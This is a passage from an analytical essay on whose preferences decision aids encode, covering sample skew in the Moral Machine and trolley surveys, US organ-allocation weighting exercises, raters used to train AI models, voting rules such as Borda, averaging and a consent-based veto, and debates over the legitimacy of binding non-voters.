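Most visitors who described themselves were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college, and only 27% were women. To see whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues used post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that its groups have the same shares as in the target population. They reweighted the US visitors who had completed the survey to match the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, on gender, age, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the effect for choosing between pedestrians and passengers, which was the second smallest.

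The check shows that the excess of young, educated men did not create the US order of priorities. But this result was almost certain in advance, because reweighting changes an average only if the groups answer differently, and the researchers had already found that they barely did. If women are six percentage points more likely than men to spare women, raising women's share of respondents from 27% to 50% changes the overall rate by only 1.4 points.

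Reweighting cannot correct for differences between visitors and non-visitors of the same age, gender, income and education. People who enjoy technology, or moral dilemmas about who should die, may have unusual views whatever their age. The check also covers only one country and nobody over 74. It tests whether the order of the effects stays the same, which does not guarantee the same decisions.

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. They add that the sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. If so, the weights may represent the first customers reasonably well, but those cars could also hit people outside that group.

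Some support comes from Bigman and Gray's more representative sample, whose forced choices followed much the same pattern.

### Three dilemmas in 42 countries

A separate part of the website presented three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a man can divert the wagon to a side track, where it will kill one person. The Loop version is similar, but the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the wagon. In the Footbridge version, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path.

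Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied, especially in Footbridge. An aid that followed each country's majority would therefore probably recommend diverting the wagon in most countries. Because average acceptance in Footbridge was so close to half, the aid could easily recommend pushing the person in one country and not in another.

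The researchers link the levels of acceptance to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. In the 23 countries with data, greater mobility went with greater acceptance of the sacrifice (a correlation of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge). People who accept such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which may hurt them more where lost friends are hard to replace. If that is right, countries may differ partly in what people are willing to say, although the researchers think social pressure could also change what people believe.

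The choice of countries can also exaggerate a difference. Many earlier studies probably overstated the gap between East and West because they compared the United States, one of the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, with China or Japan, two of the least willing Eastern ones.

Like the main experiment's sample, this one is skewed toward young, educated men. Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. More than a third were young, college-educated men. The agreement across 42 countries therefore partly reflects how similar the respondents were. An earlier survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, which used random samples of 1,000 people, eases this concern. Awad and colleagues report that it also found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop in the United States, Russia and China, and lower acceptance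 overall in China.

### Patients, professionals and the public

Groups within one country can also disagree about a decision that someone has to make. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) develops the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors. It has been moving from rules that sort patients into fixed classes to a composite score, which is a weighted sum of each patient's points for several attributes. Weimer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists five goals behind these scores: treating the sickest first, improving long-term survival, helping patients who are hard to match, giving better access to groups such as children and past living donors, and placing organs efficiently.

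To find out how people would weigh these goals, the network ran exercises using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two attributes at a time, say which matters more, and rate how much more on a scale from 1 to 9. With only two attributes, a person who thinks one is three times as important as the other gives them weights of 75% and 25%.

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports the results for lungs from 196 participants. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included recipients' families. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. The groups differed most clearly in how they balanced medical urgency against survival after the transplant. The last column of this table gives the angle formula's results for the groups' weights.

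| Whose weights | Urgency | Survival | Cases decided differently from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 36% | 64% | |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 56% | 44% | 12% |
| Scoring rule in use in 2020 | 67% | 33% | 19% |

The public and the professionals would disagree about one pair of patients in eight if urgency and survival varied independently. They would never disagree when the sicker patient also had the better prospects, because both groups favour sicker patients and patients with better prospects. If sicker patients usually do worse after surgery, as one participant argued, more pairs involve a trade-off between urgency and survival. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, they would disagree about one pair in five.

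However, the public's figures come from few people. Hospital professionals and patients made up three quarters of the participants, so the other four groups, including the general public, had at most about 49 people in total. Alcorn also notes wide variation within the groups. Both patients and hospital professionals included people with extreme views in each direction.

All the groups ranked access for patients under 18 in the top half of the six attributes, and most ranked efficient placement near the bottom. They disagreed more about other attributes. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Yet when Alcorn sorted the attributes into equity and utility, every group gave the two nearly equal weight. Agreement on broad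 principles can therefore hide disagreement about the attributes that decide cases.

The network's lung committee also completed the exercise. Its weights differed from the community's, in which each of the six groups counted equally.

| Attribute | Community | Lung committee |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 27% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% |
| Access for patients under 18 | 22% | 26% |
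| Biological difficulty of matching | 18% | 10% |
| Past living donors | 11% | 9% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 9% |

The two sets of weights are about 22 degrees apart, so they again lead to different decisions in roughly one case in eight. The committee's published figures add up to only 91%, but that share stays between 9% and 15% of cases whichever attribute the missing points belong to.

Few members of the general public took part in the kidney exercise. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, counts 431 participants, of whom 65% were hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1%, or about four people, were "general public/other". Larkin also reports results that weight the six groups equally. This prevents the professionals from dominating, but it gives each of those four people roughly 65 times the influence of a hospital professional. According to OPTN (2022),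 a member of the network's Patient Affairs Committee raised the general public's different weights at a meeting on the results. Because they come from so few people, those weights are almost no evidence of the American public's values.

A larger sample of the public is feasible. *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation* (2021) compared the priorities of 206 transplant professionals with those of a representative sample of 1,237 community members.

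Kidney participants ranked urgency first, while lung participants ranked access for children first. This doesn't necessarily mean they held different values. Most people with kidney failure can stay alive on dialysis, so the kidney exercise described the urgent patient as someone who could no longer receive it.

As Alcorn describes the plan for lungs, the committee would compare the community's weights with its own, with the requirements of federal law, and with an estimate of the weights implied by the existing rules. It would then choose several sets of weights to simulate, so the votes did not set the new rules directly. The estimate for the existing rules gave distance from the donor 81% of the weight, but that figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Even with more realistic distances, proximity counted for more than any other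 attribute. The community and the committee both wanted it to count for much less.

OPTN (2022) describes a parallel exercise for the pancreas, and OPTN (2023) describes one for the liver that was open to the public. In a talk about them, Alcorn said that the network had adjusted the exercises' role in policy each time, and that early modelling suggested the new rules would cut waiting-list deaths by more than a third.

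The network began using its composite score for lungs in March 2023. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, published in 2025, describes the development of a score for kidneys. The researchers worked with the kidney committee and cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, so members could compare thousands of possible policies on a website. This lets a committee choose weights by their likely results, which is probably better for patients than fixing weights in advance. Choosing weights this way also makes it harder to tell how much influence the participants' votes had.

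### The people who rate AI models

AI developers use pairwise comparisons in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the AI model towards replies that the second model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that the raters have often been crowdworkers, tech workers and university students.

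PRISM, an earlier attempt to ask a wider group, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples that matched the UK and US censuses. Participants talked to AI models and described in their own words how such a model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Of the participants, 49% asked for truthfulness, 23% for friendliness and care, 22% for usefulness, 22% for politeness and 21% for protection from harm.

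A different group of raters would probably still rank truthfulness first but order the other values differently. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness and care, a difference far larger than the gap between second and fifth place. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Latin American respondents were about 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness, but it would still rank well ahead of friendliness.

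These differences are tentative. The researchers tested many traits without prior hypotheses. People wrote down whatever came to mind first, so someone who did not mention politeness may still want it. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. The answers also predate current AI models, so complaints about invented facts partly concern older systems.

Respondents who valued truthfulness also had different ideas of what it requires. Some wanted the model to cite sources, some wanted it to give the consensus of experts, and others wanted it to state facts that experts or the public might dislike. Two groups could therefore give truthfulness the same weight and still prefer different replies.

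People disagreed about whether a model should seem human. Of those who mentioned it, 57% were in favour and 33% were against. This disagreement exists within the sample, so a more representative panel of raters would measure it better but would not remove it.

### Which priorities hold across populations

The preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer are the safest to generalize from one population to another. They were among the strongest in the Moral Machine experiment, and no personal trait reversed them. They are also the least useful for finding out whose values an aid encodes, since nearly any group of voters would have produced them.

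Awad and colleagues also found the preference for the young in all the groups of visitors they compared, and every group in the lung exercise gave priority to children. But the preference did not hold when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer. A builder who found the same preference in ten countries might therefore conclude that it is universal, even though all ten surveys had left out equal treatment as an answer.

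Preferences for women, fit people and those of high status vary much more in strength between countries, and they also weaken or disappear when people can choose to treat everyone equally. Groups also disagree when an aid has to trade off two things that everyone values. For example, patients, surgeons and the public can all care about both urgency and survival and still choose different patients.

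A lecturer's students may therefore be good enough voters for an aid whose decisions mostly depend on how many people it can save. If the aid has to choose between a sicker patient and one who would live longer, the lecturer needs votes from the people it will serve, and enough of them that an apparent difference between populations doesn't just reflect the opinions of four people.

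## How the rule for combining votes decides whose view prevails

After recruiting voters and measuring their views, a builder has to combine those views into one aid. The same voters can produce different aids depending on how she combines their views, as in the pantry example.

Suppose 100 people vote on how to rank kidney patients, and they disagree only about whether having young children should matter. Sixty of them give this a weight of 0, and 40 give it a weight of 1. The aid has to choose between Ann, who has young children, and Ben, who has none but scores 0.3 higher on the attributes that everyone weighs alike. The 60 prefer Ben by 0.3, while the 40 prefer Ann by 0.7 because having young children adds 1 to her score.

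If the aid takes a majority vote on each case, Ben wins by 60 to 40. He would also win with a lead of only 0.01, because the same 60 people form the majority in every contested case. If the aid averages the weights instead, children get a weight of 0.4, which no voter holds, and Ann beats Ben by 0.1. She would lose if Ben's lead were 0.5. If the leads in contested cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging gives the 40 voters who favor Ann the result they want in 40% of those cases.

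Majority voting doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Averaging takes strength into account, and in this example it does so sensibly. The 40 win when Ben's lead is small, which is when they care most about the outcome and the 60 care least. But averaging works this way only if a weight of 1 means the same thing for every voter, and the standard model gives consistent voters larger weights.

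The two rules also respond differently to a skewed sample. Suppose the population splits 60 to 40, but the builder's sample has 45 people who ignore children and 55 who count them.

| Rule | Population (60 and 40) | Sample (45 and 55) | Contested cases that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | Never picks the parent | Always picks the parent | 100% |
| Averaged weights | Picks the parent if the other patient's lead is below 0.4 | Picks the parent if the lead is below 0.55 | 15% |

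Majority voting does not always magnify a skew. If 80% of the population ignored children and only 65% of the sample did, the majority vote would still match the population's majority every time, while the average would again be off by 0.15. A skewed sample is therefore more likely to change the result of a case-by-case vote when opinion is closely divided. Even if a builder draws 25 people at random from a population split 60 to 40, she gets the wrong majority about 15% of the time.

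### When there are more than two options

Suppose a third patient, Cara, joins the list. She also has young children but is 0.1 behind Ann on the agreed attributes, so every voter ranks her below Ann. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives two points to her favourite and one to her second choice. The 60 voters rank Ben first, Ann second and Cara last, while the other 40 rank Ann first, Cara second and Ben last. Ann wins with 140 points, ahead of Ben with 120 and Cara with 40.

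With only Ann and Ben on the list, the Borda rule works like a majority vote and picks Ben. When Cara is added, the rule gives the kidney to Ann instead, even though Cara has no chance of winning. A majority vote on each pair would still pick Ben, and averaged weights would pick Ann with or without Cara. The voting-based system of 2018 avoids this problem only because it averages the weights first.

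Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known rules produce three different winners. They urge AI developers to use social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
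|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda rule, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between each pair of options. Most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so these majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest one, A over B, and B wins.

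### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can have every property people might want. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking also puts A above B. He also required that the collective order of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking follows one person's preferences regardless of everyone else's.

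A builder can still avoid a dictator, and the choice of rule still matters. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that independence should be relaxed, so that other options can affect the order of A and B. The Borda rule allows this, which is why Cara could change the result between Ann and Ben. A builder who chooses Borda should therefore check how the list of options was compiled, since adding similar patients or organisations can change the winner.

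Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, as in many of the dilemmas in this literature. It also assumes that voters might hold any rankings. If they disagree only about the weight of one attribute, majorities cannot form a cycle, because the voter with the median weight is always on the winning side. Finally, the theorem covers methods that use only rankings. Averaging also uses the size of each person's weights, so the theorem does not apply to it, but averaging has to assume that different people's weights are comparable.

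### What averaging does to minorities

Averaging gave the 40 a proportionate share of contested cases because only one weight was in dispute and the leads varied evenly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) asked what happens when two groups differ in their whole set of weights. They assumed that everyone in a group has the same weights, people report these weights directly, and each person's weights have the same overall length. They also assumed that cases vary evenly in all directions, as in the angle formula for comparing two aids.

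Let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the two groups' weights. The average lies at an angle φ from the majority's weights, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and the minority gets its way in a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. This formula gives the following shares.

| Angle between the groups | Minority of 40% | Minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 39% | 19% |
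| 90° | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 11% | 2% |

Averaging always gives the minority less than its share, and the minority loses most when the groups disagree most. If their views are nearly opposite, their weights largely cancel out, and the resulting average points almost exactly where the majority wanted. Averaging is therefore a reasonable compromise when the groups have similar priorities, but it protects a minority poorly when its priorities are very different.

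The minority can do even worse if people answer strategically. In the kidney example, each of the 60 could report a weight of −0.67 for children, which would offset the 40 weights of 1 and bring the average down to 0. The 40 could respond by reporting larger weights, and so on. Feffer and colleagues prevented this escalation by fixing the length of everyone's weights, so that people could lie only about their direction. The majority can then always cancel out whatever the minority reports, because it has more people.

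The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group would want to change given the other's. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every disputed case. For a minority of 40%, no equilibrium exists if the groups' weights are at least 138° apart, so the groups would keep changing their reports in response to each other.

These strategic results depend on what voters know. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate if each knows the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew neither, and they answered dilemmas instead of reporting weights. Members of a small hospital committee who have seen the results of a trial vote are in a better position to exaggerate. The finding about honest voters is more worrying for most decision aids because it does not depend on what voters know.

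One alternative is to take the median of each weight. An individual can't gain by exaggerating under this rule, but in the two-group setting the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. In the kidney example, the median weight on children is 0.

Another rule is to draw one voter by lottery and follow her weights. Voters then have no reason to lie, and a 40% minority has a 40% chance of getting its way. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. If an aid drew a new voter for each case, two patients with identical records and rivals could get different decisions on the same day. If it drew only once, one person's views would decide every later case. The odds in the lottery also don't depend on how much each side has at stake, whereas averaging in the kidney example gave the 40 the cases they cared about most.

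### When the aid predicts votes wrongly

The Pittsburgh food software runs its election among models fitted to the participants, and each model sometimes gets its participant's preferences wrong. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually still give the same result as the participants' true preferences. They assumed that each voter has her own true ranking of the options, and that the probability of the model predicting any particular ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs that ranking puts in the wrong order.

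The researchers proved that the Borda rule is robust to errors in predicting voters' preferences. If one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's under the true preferences, the chance that prediction errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required gap depends on how the researchers measured the models' accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time about organisations far apart in a participant's ranking, it makes more mistakes about close ones, so the gap has to be larger.

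Kahng and colleagues also proved that a large family of other rules lacks this robustness. These rules adopt the ranking formed by the majorities between pairs of options whenever those majorities are consistent. The family includes ranked pairs and Copeland, which scores options by the pairwise contests they win. The researchers constructed an example in which any such rule would probably put two options in the wrong order, even though the margins between the options were substantial.

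A likely reason is that prediction errors can easily reverse a close majority. If 12 of 23 participants prefer one pantry to another, and each predicted vote has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the predicted majority will favour the wrong pantry about 38% of the time. With only two pantries, the Borda rule would give the same wrong result. But when the software ranks hundreds of organisations, a pantry's Borda score depends on its comparisons with all the others, and many of the errors cancel out.

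This supports the choice of Borda in Pittsburgh as protection against random errors, but not against a misunderstanding that many participants shared. The proof assumes that all the models are about equally accurate, whereas the Pittsburgh models differed widely. It also assumes that the goal is to match the Borda result on true preferences, so it can't show that Borda is the fairest way to settle a disagreement.

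Borda is not necessarily better by other standards. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares rules by how far the winner's total benefit to voters can fall short of the total benefit from the best option. Under one model of how people vote, it proves the same upper limit on this shortfall for Borda and Copeland.

### Borda on Moral Machine data

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tested the Borda rule on the choices of 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas. They checked how often each person's choices agreed with each of six moral principles. Three were forms of utilitarianism: save the most lives of any kind, save the most human lives, or save the most years of human life. The other three were to sacrifice the passengers before any pedestrians, to do the same but otherwise avoid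 swerving, and to save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

The researchers then set up an imaginary parliament of 100 members and gave each principle seats in proportion to its support. The parliament decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by the Borda rule, or by letting the largest bloc decide everything. With two options, the Borda rule normally gives the same result as a majority vote, but here it could differ because members whose principle did not settle a dilemma could give both options zero points.

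Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated. Borda seemed to do well on average, but the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle. The researchers declined to claim that Borda was better, and said that even a statistically significant advantage would be misleading.

The researchers said their result depends on how they turned ethical theories into rules. They left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise, and they calculated life-years by assuming that every child was 10 years old, every adult 35 and every senior 60. They also said that good average results do not show that the car would behave acceptably in an unusual case, and they expected any of these voting systems to produce some undesirable decisions.

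Another problem with the count is that each of the three utilitarian principles earns its own seats in parliament, even though they overlap and a choice that saves more people can respect all three at once. If the researchers had divided the principle about legal crossing into three similar versions, obeying the law would have gained influence without any respondent changing an answer. An attribute can gain influence in the same way when a builder divides it into several.

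### Rules hidden inside a fitted model

A builder can also adopt a voting rule without noticing. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers of all their kidney voters. When every voter compares every pair of profiles once, as theirs did, this model ranks the profiles by how many comparisons they won. If the voters are consistent, that is the Borda order, so the pooled model shares Borda's weakness. It would score Ben higher than Ann if the survey covered only the two of them, but Ann higher than Ben if the survey also included Cara.

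AI developers face the same problem when they train language models on people's choices between replies. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the usual method assumes all the raters' choices reflect a single true standard of quality, apart from some noise. If the raters have different values, the method treats their disagreement as error and combines their views in a way that is hard to inspect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably lack properties that people want from a voting rule.

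Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, explain why collecting more votes does not avoid this kind of moral choice. (Kevin Baum is not the Baum cited above on standing and manipulation.) They distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an option. Developers often turn to social aggregation because they can't agree on a moral theory, but they still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Fewer people will notice those moral choices.

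One example of moral aggregation is a platform deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. One consideration favours removing it, the protection of children, and one counts against, the loss of a historical record. Two favour keeping it, its historical importance and its being in the public domain, and one counts against. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations, the platform may keep the photograph but not remove it. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, it may do neither. The two rules give different results from the same ratings, even before any voters disagree.

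The two papers are closer than Baum and Slavkovik suggest when they present this partly as a criticism of Conitzer and colleagues, who also treat the choice of people, questions and rule as open problems. Conitzer and colleagues expect social choice methods to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. Baum and Slavkovik add that each choice needs a moral justification that the votes cannot supply. Both papers give builders reason to publish the individual models and the rule along with the final weights, so that others can see what a different rule would have done.

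### Giving each group a fixed share

A builder can stop a large group from dominating by setting how much weight each group gets. The US lung exercise gave its six groups equal weight, and the Pittsburgh participants chose their groups' weights themselves. Suppose the 40 voters who count children are all patients and the 60 who ignore them are all hospital staff. The average becomes 0.5 if the two groups have equal weight, and 0.75 if patients get three quarters of the weight.

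When each group is united, the final weight on children equals the share of influence that the builder gives the patients. Fixing the shares openly is better than letting them depend on who answered. But the builder then settles the disagreement herself, unless someone else has the authority to set the shares. Even with equal shares, the result depends on how she divides people into groups. If she counts doctors and nurses as two groups, staff have two thirds of the influence instead of half, and the final weight on children falls to 0.33.

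A builder can instead aim for a proportionate share over many decisions, so that a 40% minority wins about 40% of contested cases. This suits a food charity, where a pantry that loses today can get the next donation. It is harder to defend when allocating kidneys, because a patient who loses may not get another chance. Language models have more room for compromise. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could list several answers that together represent what people think, or vary its answer to a controversial question.

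### Requiring consent

An aid doesn't have to adopt any of the options voters consider. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) studies rules that decide which options have society's consent. Each voter says how much she likes each option and which ones she finds acceptable. The rule may then pass all, some or none of the options.

A simple version passes every option that at least half of the voters accept. This guarantees broad support, but 51 people can still impose something that the other 49 find intolerable. Dong and colleagues therefore also let minorities block options. Under the rule they favour, which they call the approval-weighted veto core, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

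size of the group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that the whole group prefers to it

A larger group can block more options, and an option with few supporters is easier to block. Even if everyone else opposes them, 10 voters out of 100 can block about 11% of the options, and 40 can block 67%. An option passes only if at least half of the voters accept it.

In the kidney example, the options are the possible weights on children, from 0 to 1. Suppose each voter accepts any weight within 0.6 of her own. The 60 voters whose own weight is 0 then accept weights from 0 to 0.6, and the 40 whose own weight is 1 accept weights from 0.4 to 1.

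| Distance each voter accepts | Accepted by half, 60 and 40 | Accepted by half, 45 and 55 | Passes the veto rule, either sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 only |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | None |

The skewed sample changes which weights half of the voters accept, but it doesn't change the result under the veto rule, because both groups are large enough in either sample to block weights they find unacceptable. This is an important advantage for a builder who doubts that her sample has the right proportions, but she loses it when a group is badly underrepresented. If only 10 of the 100 voters counted children and everyone accepted a distance of 0.6, those 10 could block only weights below 0.11.

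Dong and colleagues tried their rules on Moral Machine data. They treated each of 137 countries as one voter, with a single set of 24 weights fitted to the choices of the site's visitors from that country. They generated 60 elections, each with 100 random policies for a car. In half the elections, a country accepted the 20, 30 or 40 policies that scored highest under its weights. In the other half, it accepted any policy that matched its preferences in most of the dilemmas where those preferences were strong.

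In all 60 elections, at least one policy was acceptable to every country. The approval-weighted rule never passed a policy that fewer than half of the countries accepted, whereas a rule that relied only on a proportionate veto passed one in every election. The simple majority threshold never passed a policy that a minority could have blocked under that veto, so for these data, the threshold alone gave minorities the protection that the veto would have provided.

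The experiment was an easy test for consent because averaging the visitors within each country removed most of the disagreement before the election began. The countries' averages were so similar that the approval-weighted rule never had to reject every option. Giving each country one vote also made a small country count as much as a very large one. The researchers' kidney data, in which 301 individuals voted on simulated patients, were a harder test. In 37 of 60 elections using those data, the simple threshold passed an option that a minority could have blocked.

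Using such a rule in a real aid would require more information than most surveys collect. A person who picks Ann over Ben has not said whether she finds either choice acceptable, so the researchers had to infer acceptance from her weights. They also assumed that voters are honest, although a voter can block more compromises by calling all of them unacceptable.

Abstaining has consequences too. If no weight on children passes, the software can refer Ann and Ben to a committee, but the kidney still has to go to someone. For a car with failed brakes, doing nothing means staying on course. The builder therefore has to choose a default in advance for cases where the voters do not consent, and a lack of consent then favours whoever benefits from that default.

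### Separate aids for separate communities

If the 60 and the 40 lived in different towns with their own hospitals, each town could have its own aid, with a weight of 0 in one and 1 in the other, instead of sharing an average of 0.4. Baum and Slavkovik support this kind of separation when a device serves one person. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want her phone to block nude images, and a vote among all phone users would override her for no good reason. Baum and Slavkovik base this view on a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves some matters for individuals to decide. Sen also showed that no rule can always satisfy this condition together with other reasonable ones.

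Separate aids are harder to defend when one community's decisions affect another. A kidney exchange finds more matches in a large pool, so dividing the pool could leave some patients without a transplant. A car programmed with one town's weights can drive into the next town and hit people who rejected those weights. Separate aids still leave minorities within each community. Each aid also needs its own sample, so a builder who divides 100 voters between two towns has less evidence about either town.

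### People who were never sampled

All of these rules use only the recorded votes, so two populations that produce the same votes get the same aid, whatever the people who were not asked believe. Suppose the 100 kidney voters all come from a campus, and another 100 people in the exchange think that having children should count against a patient. No rule for combining the campus votes can reveal that second group's view. A lottery among the voters will never select anyone from the group, a proportional rule gives it no share because it cast no votes, and it has no power to block an option.

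A builder could count everyone she failed to ask as withholding consent. If 60 of the 100 campus voters accepted a weight, only 30% of the 200 people affected would count as supporting it, and it would not pass. This would protect the people she missed from weights they might reject, but the aid could hardly ever act.

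## When the resulting weights have authority over others

A procedure is legitimate if people who disagree with its result still have good reason to accept that result. A town can fine a visitor for breaking a parking ban he had no vote on, because an elected council made the rule under its legal powers and he can appeal the fine. The builder of a decision aid has a community's answers to dilemmas but no such authority, so she needs another reason why a patient or pedestrian who rejects the weights should accept the resulting decisions.

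The usual reason is a democratic argument with three premises:

1. People reasonably disagree about the dilemma, and no agreed moral standard settles it.
2. Everyone who must live with the decision should have an equal say in it.
3. Answering dilemmas is a way of having a say.

The conclusion is that the combined answers may bind everyone, including those who would have answered differently. But even if all three premises are true, the argument applies only to people who had the chance to answer. To justify binding anyone else, the builder must also show that the voters can speak for them.

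### Public preference and morality

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacks the reasoning he finds behind the Moral Machine experiment. As he reconstructs it, the researchers find out what the public prefers and tell buyers and manufacturers that cars programmed to follow those preferences follow the best solutions. They then presume that public agreement gives moral licence, and conclude that cars may sacrifice people outside to protect those inside. Harris thinks every step fails. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, quote his comparison of this reasoning to deciding whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer.

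The comparison is a good objection to using votes as proof of what is right. But the democratic argument is only that voting is a fair way to act when people can't agree, much as a council can vote on where to put a bus lane without claiming that the result is a moral truth. Harris's objection to the presumed licence is harder to answer, because agreement among voters does not obviously permit them to harm someone who never agreed.

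Harris uses two English cases to argue that a mature democracy needs far more than a tally of preferences before it imposes death on an innocent person. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy who had fallen into a coma, although they had acted to save themselves and a third man. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker one would die, but only after a long legal process, and it limited the judgment to that case.

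Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change. In a constitutional democracy, a majority preference can become law as long as it respects basic rights, so a conflict with existing law does not show that the preference is immoral. They also point out that the English cases concerned emergencies, whereas a government that regulates cars decides in advance about accidents that will recur. Their argument is a good defence of asking the public, but it places the authority with the legislature, since on their account a preference binds people only after a parliament enacts it.

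Rights can rule out even a very popular preference. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) is the report of a commission of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates appointed by Germany's transport minister. It states that a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, said in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM, that the reason for this rule is that human dignity is inviolable. The rule conflicts with the strong preference of Moral Machine visitors for sparing the young.

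A defender of the votes could answer that age differs from sex or race. Most people are young and later old, so a rule that favours the young could treat whole lives equally. However, people who are already old when the rule begins are disadvantaged by it without ever having been protected by it. Paulo and colleagues are also wary of votes in which a majority turns against a minority it can identify, as when a population that is 70% elderly votes to save the elderly. The reason for giving everyone an equal say is that each person counts equally. A majority that uses its say to give others less protection undermines that reason, so there is a good case for settling basic rights before the voting starts.

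Outside those limits, moral theory often doesn't settle the disagreement. As Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, while some other philosophers would forbid it. Strict egalitarians would presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. Philosophers' intuitions also shift with the wording of a case, so leaving the choice to them risks replacing the tyranny of the majority with the tyranny of a small, unusual group.

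The premise that no agreed standard exists is therefore true of only some attributes. Sex is not a valid reason to save someone under any of the three theories that Savulescu and colleagues examine (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism), so the researchers would ignore a preference for saving women, however popular. They would also ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group. The Moral Machine did not ask about ethnicity, but smaller studies suggest that some people would have expressed such a preference.

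### Equal say and existing institutions

The premise about equal say does not settle who must live with a decision, and theories of standing disagree about this. It also does not settle whether each decision needs its own vote when citizens of a democracy already elect the people who oversee hospitals and license cars.

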